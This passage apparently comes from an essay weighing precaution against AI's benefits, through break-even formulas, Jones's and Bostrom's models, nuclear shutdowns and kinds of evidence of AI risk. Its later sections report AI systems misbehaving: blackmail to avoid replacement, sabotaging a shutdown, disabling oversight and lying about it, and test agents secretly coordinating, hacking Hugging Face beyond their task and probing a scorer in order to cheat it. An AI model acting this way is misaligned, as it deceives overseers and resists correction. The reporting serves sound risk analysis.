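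The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from cases in which nobody can calculate an average outcome. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called *maximin*. Applied everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since it would forbid crossing a road whenever doing so might kill you. Gardiner therefore limits it with three conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must either lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to disregard the ones they have. They must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

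Human extinction from AI meets two of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, because it is clearly unacceptable and nobody has reliable odds of it happening. The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to satisfy. A healthy person in a rich country might give up the benefits of faster AI progress without much regret, but somebody with an incurable disease might care about little else. Maximin also requires the cautious option to guarantee a tolerable minimum, which a pause doesn't do if other developers ignore it. People who think AI catastrophe is fantasy will say that the realism condition fails, and Gardiner's conditions identify that disagreement without settling it.

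### The problem of tiny probabilities

One objection to this reasoning is that if L is large enough, p* becomes so small that the probability of almost any imagined catastrophe will exceed it. Suppose the loss in the invented AI case includes future generations and amounts to 50 million years of output. With r at 0.1, restraint would be worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe were above two in a billion. No study can distinguish a probability of two in a billion from zero, so anybody who can imagine a catastrophe could demand restraint. Philosophers call the general problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

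The same trick can be used to argue against restraint. Someone could claim that stopping AI has a three in a billion chance of preventing the discovery that would have saved humanity from an asteroid. Nobody can say which of the two invented probabilities should be larger, so neither gives a reason to act.

One remedy is to ignore every probability below some limit. But the result depends on how people divide up the risks, since a hundred releases may each be below the limit while their combined risk is far above it. Gardiner's realism condition is a better filter because it requires a credible account of how the harm would happen. Estimates of small probabilities also need support from experience. Price recalls that NASA managers aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one shuttle flight in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers' estimate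 was closer to the shuttle's record, in which two of 135 flights ended in disaster.

The objection has less force against AI restraint if the probability isn't tiny. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. These are opinions that the researchers couldn't check against past cases. But even half the lower estimate would exceed both break-even points in the invented case, 0.2 and 2 percent. Anyone who rejects restraint in that case has to explain why the estimates are too high by more than a factor of two, or why restraint would achieve less than the example assumes.

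### Growth against survival

The invented case leaves out what people might gain from AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, includes those gains in a formal model. Jones first supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. He chose both figures for illustration and says the extinction figures are "completely made up".

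Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people become richer, because they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption. Society should therefore use the AI until the ratio has risen from six to ten, and then stop.

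How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run it for 40 years, with consumption rising 55-fold and about a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't run the AI at all under either assumption, because the ratio is already above the new break-even value of five.

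In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once when society adopts AI, and the alternative is never to adopt it. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. Its last column also assumes that AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate, unlimited consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
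|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because their benefit has no such limit in the model and is measured in years of life, as the danger is. At a risk of 5 to 10 percent, the range of the survey medians, a society described by either row should refuse an AI that only raises growth to 10 percent a year but accept one that also halves the death rate.

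Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. If AI leaves the death rate unchanged, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as Jones discounts the future less, because extinction would destroy an endless future. If AI extends lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result depends on letting extra years of life make up for a high chance that nobody lives them. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 percent chance of everyone dying the same as the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many people see the first as worse.

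Jones's second model compares only AI now with AI never, so it can't show whether to delay until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the work to cover pauses. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best for certain input values.

Jones later asked how much a society should spend on reducing the risk if AI is coming anyway. His answer has the same structure as the break-even formula. The best ratio of spending to consumption is the effectiveness of the spending, times the risk, times the value of a life. With cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life, the ratio is about 1.8 percent. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best level of spending averages more than 8 percent of national income, even with no weight on future generations. For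 comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its income to deal with a mortality risk from Covid-19 of roughly 0.3 percent.

In the model, spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The effectiveness of the money is also the least certain input. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and fears that a sudden large increase in funding could increase the danger. Jones varies effectiveness widely, but never below zero. If some safety spending makes AI more dangerous, r is negative, and that spending isn't justified however likely a catastrophe is.

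### When to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches conclusions much less favourable to long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares the decision to develop superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, to a heart patient's decision about risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now.

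His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives and goes well, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once would therefore increase expected lifespan if the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about medicine. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

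A choice between building superintelligence now and never building it leaves out the option of making it safer first. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
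| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The waits in the table come from comparing the deaths during each year of delay with the gain in safety. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth in a year, the chance of a good outcome rises from 80 to 82 percent, a relative improvement of 2.5 percent. The gain and the loss are about equal from the start, so the best wait is short. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the first year raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 percent, a relative improvement of 10 percent, and waiting is worthwhile until the yearly gain shrinks to match the deaths.

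The top row depends heavily on how much people value distant years of life. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent annually, a 50 percent risk that never falls becomes a reason never to launch, rather than a reason to launch at once. He also says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine developed without superintelligence would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years.

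In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, and later has diminishing returns. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full use. He also adds imperfect safety tests. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results allow an earlier launch. This is another example of option value, since the length of the delay depends on what people learn. But without the assumed burst of safety progress, a pause would lose most of its value in the model.

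*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts humanity's survival first and still finds that launching AGI at a risk of a few percent could be rational. It compares the danger of launching with the other dangers that build up while humanity waits.

Bostrom's analysis is narrowest in counting only the interests of existing people. He leaves future generations for later work and doesn't claim to have found the best timing overall. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that society obviously shouldn't base its decisions on the interests of existing people alone. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to unborn generations or people in other countries. That may be true of governments, but it doesn't justify leaving out future generations when the possible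 loss includes everyone who would otherwise have lived.

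## What does restraint cost, and can it do harm itself?

The C in the break-even formula covers everything people lose through restraint, and some of those losses may be the same kind of harm that restraint is meant to prevent. This is the basis of Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle. He argues that if any credible threat of serious harm is enough to forbid an activity, the principle also forbids the alternatives, because each of them threatens somebody too. A regulator who applied it consistently could therefore neither approve the activity nor refuse it. For example, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients may die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power removes the danger of a meltdown, but the country may burn more coal instead.

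People who invoke the principle seldom feel paralysed because, Sunstein argues, they look at only some of the risks, usually the new or vivid ones. A takeover by machines is easier to picture than a cancer drug that arrives three years late. The same bias can also work against caution, since a company's managers see lost sales more clearly than a disaster nobody has experienced.

Daniel Steel replies that regulators should judge a precaution's possible harms by the same standard as the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a regulator wants to hold back the virus model from the earlier example for six months, because specialists can describe a believable way it might help somebody kill thousands of people. The regulator must then ask whether there is an equally believable way the delay would kill thousands. If there isn't, the principle recommends the delay without contradicting itself. If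 there is, perhaps because researchers need the model to design a vaccine during an epidemic, the regulator has to change the measure, for instance by giving only those researchers access.

Steel's test removes the paralysis, but it requires regulators to investigate a precaution's side effects as carefully as the original danger. Those side effects can be large.

### Two nuclear shutdowns

Japan closed its nuclear reactors after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011. The closures show that a safety measure can itself do harm, although they are not an example of restraint before harm because they followed an accident. Electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi compare these deaths with those from the accident. They knew of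 no death directly attributable to radiation, although projections put the eventual total at 130, and an estimated 1,232 people died because of the evacuation. If higher prices had the same effect across the whole country, the deaths they caused would probably outnumber those from the accident within four years.

That comparison doesn't show that closing the reactors was a mistake. To show that, one would have to compare deaths from higher electricity prices with deaths from any further accidents the closures prevented. The evacuation was also a precaution, and without it radiation might have killed more than 130 people.

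Germany's shutdown is closer to the AI case, because the Fukushima accident happened in another country. Around 2000, the German government planned to close all its reactors by 2022, but a later government extended the lives of the newest ones. After the accident, that later government returned to the 2022 date, closing eight of the country's 17 reactors at once and two more by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used machine learning on power-station records to predict how much each station would generate each hour with and without the closures.

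Jarvis and colleagues estimated that nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower because of the closures. Hard-coal stations made up more than half of the gap by generating 32 percent more than they otherwise would have, and most of the rest came from imports and gas. The extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from these deaths. In the peer-reviewed version (2022), they gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

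The benefits were fewer accidents and less nuclear waste, which Jarvis and colleagues valued at about $0.2 billion a year. Even when they multiplied the value per unit of electricity by ten, the benefits came to only $2 billion a year. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) acknowledges that these benefits are hard to quantify, but the break-even formula gives a rough check. The highest estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite for the cost of the Fukushima accident is $750 billion. Leaving waste aside, a shutdown that costs $12 billion a year breaks even only if the closed reactors would have had an accident that bad about every 60 years. If the shutdown costs €3 billion a year, it breaks even at one such accident roughly every 200 years.

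A regulator who closed reactors because they might kill thousands would fail Steel's test if coal replaced them. Coal smoke also kills thousands within a few years, and the evidence for those deaths is much stronger. Closing coal-fired stations before the reactors might avoid most of the harm. The harm done by restraining an AI model likewise depends on what people use instead, which might be an older model, a less careful company's model or no AI at all.

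### How often are precautions mistaken?

Critics of the precautionary principle expect it to produce many false alarms. The European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports mostly describe dangers that nobody acted on despite warnings. The second report also addresses the critics' complaint, in a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The chapter draws on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which identified 88 alleged false alarms through a literature search and expert interviews.

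According to a summary on the website Irish Environment, only four of the 88 cases were false alarms: the swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about 30 cases, the evidence pointed to a real risk. In the rest, either scientists still didn't know whether there was a risk, or people had defined the risk poorly.

This is good evidence that critics have been too quick to call precautions mistaken. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are false alarms, because the 88 cases came from a list of complaints rather than a list of precautions. The unresolved cases may also turn out either way. A precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good. Germany's reactor shutdown guarded against accidents that do happen, but it may well have killed more people than it saved.

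### What would AI restraint put off?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, published a report in 2019 on ten ways precaution holds back AI. Its list includes slower and more expensive development, fewer choices for consumers, weaker economic growth and a weaker position against China. These are real drawbacks, but ITIF is attacking the strong form of the precautionary principle. Its own version of the innovation principle allows necessary guardrails, so a supporter of weak precaution might disagree with ITIF only about which guardrails are necessary.

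The largest potential loss is in medicine and living standards. Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cites economic models in which AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer, and adds that it could speed up cures for disease and ageing. A common reply draws on an older argument by Nick Bostrom, who at the time gave weight to everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Barnett objects that this argument treats people alive today as replaceable. It also assumes that a civilisation would be just as valuable after a very long delay.

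A short delay to frontier models may cost much less than these forecasts suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who oppose limiting who can build powerful AI, argue that many obstacles slow the spread of AI through the economy. If so, a hospital still learning to use last year's model would lose little if next year's came six months late. It would lose far more if a regulator stopped it from using AI at all.

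### What if others carry on?

Restraint by a careful developer may let a careless one take the lead. Suppose a careful firm and a rival are competing to build a powerful system. The risk of disaster is 5 percent if the careful firm builds it first and 10 percent if the rival does. The rival has a 20 percent chance of winning, so the overall risk is 6 percent. The careful firm could delay and cut its own risk to 4 percent. If the delay raises the rival's chance of winning to 50 percent, the overall risk rises to 7 percent, and r in the break-even formula is negative. If it raises the rival's chance only to 30 percent, the overall risk falls to 5.8 percent.

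These figures are invented, but they show why the size of the lead matters. In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that adversaries can match the best models within months. A leader in that position can take precautions that delay it by a few months without falling far behind, but not by several years. People who think AI is far from ordinary can also worry about falling behind. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the West must not slow the development of its defensive abilities while its adversaries speed up work on their offensive ones.

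The objection is strongest against a long pause by a single firm or country. It is weaker against rules that cover a whole market, because a government can require foreign models to meet the same conditions before anyone sells them there. The objection also assumes that rivals would continue at the same speed, but a firm that mostly copies the leader will slow down when the leader does.

### Pauses that end abruptly or never end

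Factories would keep making AI chips during a pause in training. If the supply of chips doubles every year, developers returning from a three-year pause could immediately train a model with eight times as much computing power as before. This stored-up capacity is called a compute overhang. Developers would have skipped the intermediate models that might have shown people what to expect.

An overhang makes progress more abrupt after a pause, but powerful AI wouldn't necessarily arrive sooner than it would have without the pause. Governments could make progress less abrupt by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. The overhang might also be smaller if chip makers built fewer chips during the pause, although customers would still want chips to run existing models.

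Barnett thinks fear of a sudden jump is one reason a pause might never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was supposed to last three months, became part of the permanent phase-out. Barnett expects an AI pause to become permanent too if developers have to prove that their systems are safe, because he knows of no way to prove it.

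Barnett also expects a long pause to become harder to enforce over time. He suggests that training a human-level AI might eventually take only as much computation as about $1 million could buy in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years. At that rate, if an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, the price would return to its old level within about a decade. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computation. By one estimate, the amount needed for image recognition halved every nine months. If that continued for AI in general, the two trends together would cancel the price rise in roughly two years. Barnett concludes that stopping AI for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, which could damage institutions and culture in ways that outlast the pause.

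A long restriction is not always a mistake. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests above ground is still in force, and the fallout it prevents would still be harmful. The danger is that a restriction will outlast the reasons for it. Governments can guard against that by making a pause expire unless renewed, and by choosing a condition for ending restraint that developers could meet. Barnett's warning about a police state applies to bans that must hold for decades, so it has little bearing on a one-year pause.

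Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, and says he would accept a police state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he found the arguments for expecting a catastrophe too abstract, with little evidence from real systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence from a real system, though of a far smaller harm.

### If AI is an ordinary technology

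Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic limits could increase the dangers they are meant to reduce. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and they worry most about people using it to gain power or exploit others. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make this risk worse by concentrating power. It would also leave many products depending on the same models, so one flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the close access they need to study the models' safety.

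In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI can do harm, but they call catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They also reject break-even calculations for AI, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate the probabilities. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

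Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For the virus model, a government could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which would hinder a terrorist with or without AI. It could also help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix weaknesses that hackers might exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it. It later lifted those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

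The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, also wants less precaution. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that the European Union designed its risk categories for an older kind of AI, and that they don't suit models such as ChatGPT. It recommends rules for specific applications instead. Such rules make sense when the danger comes from a particular use, such as diagnosing patients. But they would have done little to prevent the July break-in, which happened before there was any application to regulate.

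Resilience has a similar weakness, because it depends on having time to prepare and on society surviving the first harm. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, the defences may not be ready. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the American government's record on resilience as "underwhelming", and explain that resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies.

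One of their proposals, the open release of models, also does badly by their own standard. They favour it as a way to spread power but admit that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want policymakers to be ready to change course. Changing course may be impossible for models whose weights anyone can download.

The two approaches are easier to combine than they may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, and that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. A few months' delay could give hospitals time to repair their systems before hackers get a new model. That would reduce the risk even if every rival had caught up by the end of the delay.

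### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne object that preventing small failures may lead to a larger one later. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may kill her.

The argument about AI has the same structure. Suppose that an AI system is sure to fail at some point, where failure means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful, so they make the expected outcome worse, and nobody should adopt them.

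One reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so that the failure never comes. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people, and because preventing every disaster takes much more precision than causing one. Another reply is that other measures could limit the damage when the failure comes. They answer that these measures also depend on fallible people and may postpone the failure too.

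The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. If the chalk gave the climber a good chance of reaching the top safely, refusing it could be the deadly choice. The argument also assumes that safety measures let AI become more powerful, which is true of only some measures. It is true of filters that let a company release the virus model and keep building stronger ones, but a ban on stronger models is more like telling the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their argument, so the argument can support restraint as well as count against safety work. A short pause could still act like chalk if it reassured investors and brought more money into AI.

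The argument is most convincing where small failures would have led people to act more carefully, as with the banks in Vredenburgh's example. But people can also learn from failures that kill nobody. If Gyges is right that AI companies began watching their systems more closely after the July break-in, they learned from an incident that did a tiny fraction of the harm of 10,000 deaths.

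## What evidence of danger can there be before the harm?

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so the probability p in the break-even formula has to be estimated from indirect evidence. The table ranks five kinds of such evidence by how much each should influence someone undecided about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
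| Near misses | That AI systems do dangerous things outside a staged experiment | How much worse the outcome could have been |
| Laboratory demonstrations | That a kind of behaviour is possible | How often it would happen in ordinary use |
| Theory | How a catastrophe could come about | How likely it is |
| Small real harms | What damage AI already does, and how well people respond | Whether the damage could grow into a catastrophe |
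| Expert estimates | A figure to put into the formula | Whether the figure is right |

Expert estimates come last because experts base them on the other four kinds of evidence, so someone who has already weighed those would count much of the same evidence twice by adding the estimates. Theory's place in this order is specific to AI, since in physics theory has sometimes settled whether an experiment could cause a catastrophe before anyone ran it.

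### The bomb and the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion could heat the surrounding air enough to fuse atomic nuclei in it, and the energy released might heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller raised this with Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, and with other colleagues. They concluded that it would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

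Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, though perhaps not in exactly the form that had persuaded people during the war. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The gain would come mainly from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. The main loss comes from nuclei passing energy to electrons, which radiate it away, because air is too transparent to hold the radiation in.

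Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made the assumptions most favourable to a disaster, such as that nuclei colliding hard enough would react every time and release as much energy as the likeliest reaction could. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so they didn't need to know the true reaction rate. The margin became thin only at temperatures that would have required bombs far larger than any then planned, and at that size a further process would have removed energy from the hot air.

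They still cautioned that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work highly desirable. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California ruled out a spreading reaction in the air or the oceans under any circumstances. They also calculated that the danger would be real only if the oceans had 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and somebody set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

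A theoretical prediction can be wrong because the calculation leaves out a process that matters. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they believed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. Nielsen is glad that physicists made this mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen, since they had also relied on calculations to conclude that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

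*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, argues that evidence includes more than observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. That is correct, but physicists can make the prediction because they know how much energy the reaction releases. AI researchers have no corresponding quantity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says that developers can't fully predict what behaviour training will produce, and that experts don't agree on which abilities a system would need to escape human control. The three physicists put the worst plausible value into an equation for nitrogen and found that the disaster still didn't happen. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI or state the conditions under which a disaster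 would happen.

AI theory mostly describes how a system could end up with the wrong goal. A developer may reward something that only resembles what the developer wants. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system may also learn the wrong goal from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. People have reproduced these mechanisms, and testers can use them to decide what to look for, but they don't provide a value for p.

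### Provoking the behaviour on purpose

A laboratory demonstration tests whether a feared behaviour can happen at all. In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several developers. They put each model in charge of email at an invented company, where it could read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Instructing the models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

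The researchers had arranged the emails so that blackmail was close to the only way for the model to avoid replacement. Such situations are rare in real offices, so the 96 percent rate is almost no evidence of the rate in ordinary use. But an artificial setting can also make a model look safer than it is. In a variation of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

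In another experiment from 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of simple maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the end. Palisade told the model to allow this, yet in 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the shutdown program. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the model was resolving a conflict between two instructions, because Palisade had also told it to finish the problems. They added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority, and o3 complied. That result suggests that o3 was not particularly disposed to keep itself switched on. But it had still disabled an off switch because of a badly worded request, and such requests are common.

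Bengio and colleagues found the same limits across the field in February 2026. In laboratory tests, models had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, for example when researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs". The models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they did not consistently behave like this in everyday use. Such experiments refute the claim that no AI system would ever do such a thing, but evidence from outside the laboratory is needed to learn how often it happens when nobody is trying to provoke it.

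### What happened in July 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face provided some evidence of danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August 2026, describe the break-in. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the second account with a researcher from Redwood Research.

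OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents worked on separate virtual computers, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, so some were probably impossible.

Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a system they shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

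METR concluded that the operation's main purpose was to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into passing them. Most of the agents had already got the hidden string by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the operation did not improve their scores.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but went ahead. One stopped because the action was unauthorised, then resumed after another agent posted a "go" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. OpenAI's security staff didn't receive an alert about the agents until 19 July, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

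The METR investigation is more independent than a company's account of its own accident, but it has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says it noted any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

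Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require a system with sufficient abilities, an inclination to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. OpenAI did not lose control in July by that definition, because once it knew about the agents, it could stop them by ending the test runs. But the incident is new evidence of what AI systems can do. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged sustained autonomous operation to be beyond existing agents, which lost track of long tasks. Five months later, hundreds of agents kept a joint project going for days.

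Log files from a near miss also can't directly show what would have happened if one detail had been different. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to establish whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether a particular round of training caused the behaviour. In July the agents' goal was a better test score, and nobody yet knows how they would have behaved if achieving it had required something much worse.

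### Was it only poor supervision?

Sceptics can accept all these facts and conclude only that a company ran a hacking test carelessly. OpenAI's own account gives them considerable support. The company had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products. When it later repeated the test with the setup used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The software that monitors models' reasoning was not running on these tests. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

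In July, before METR had published, Fortune (2026) gave a milder account of the agents' conduct, reporting that they were simply completing a task and may not even have regarded it as cheating. METR's transcripts show that some agents wrote down that the target was out of bounds, which makes it hard to maintain that those agents didn't regard it as cheating. The agents probably were just completing a task, but that isn't very comforting, because most theoretical arguments about AI catastrophe also involve no malice, only a system that pursues a goal by means its owners would have forbidden.

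Poor supervision explains why nobody stopped the agents for so long, but OpenAI treats their attack on an outside company as a separate failure, to which it thinks training contributed. Its investigators found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run behind the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company used this incident to improve that monitoring, so the claim is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one.

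The sceptical reading changes the remedy more than the level of concern. If supervision was the weak point, supervising better is the easiest way to reduce the risk, and stopping development would give up more than necessary. But the sceptic then has to assume that every developer will supervise well every time, including those with less money than OpenAI and those that publish their models' weights.

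### Have harms been observed already?

The phrase "before harms are observed" now fits only some of the risks from AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* divides these risks into two groups, following an earlier edition of the international review. There is clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, biased or unreliable output, and violations of privacy. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control, the evidence in 2025 was unclear but growing. The evidence on hacking has since become clearer, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of any kind.

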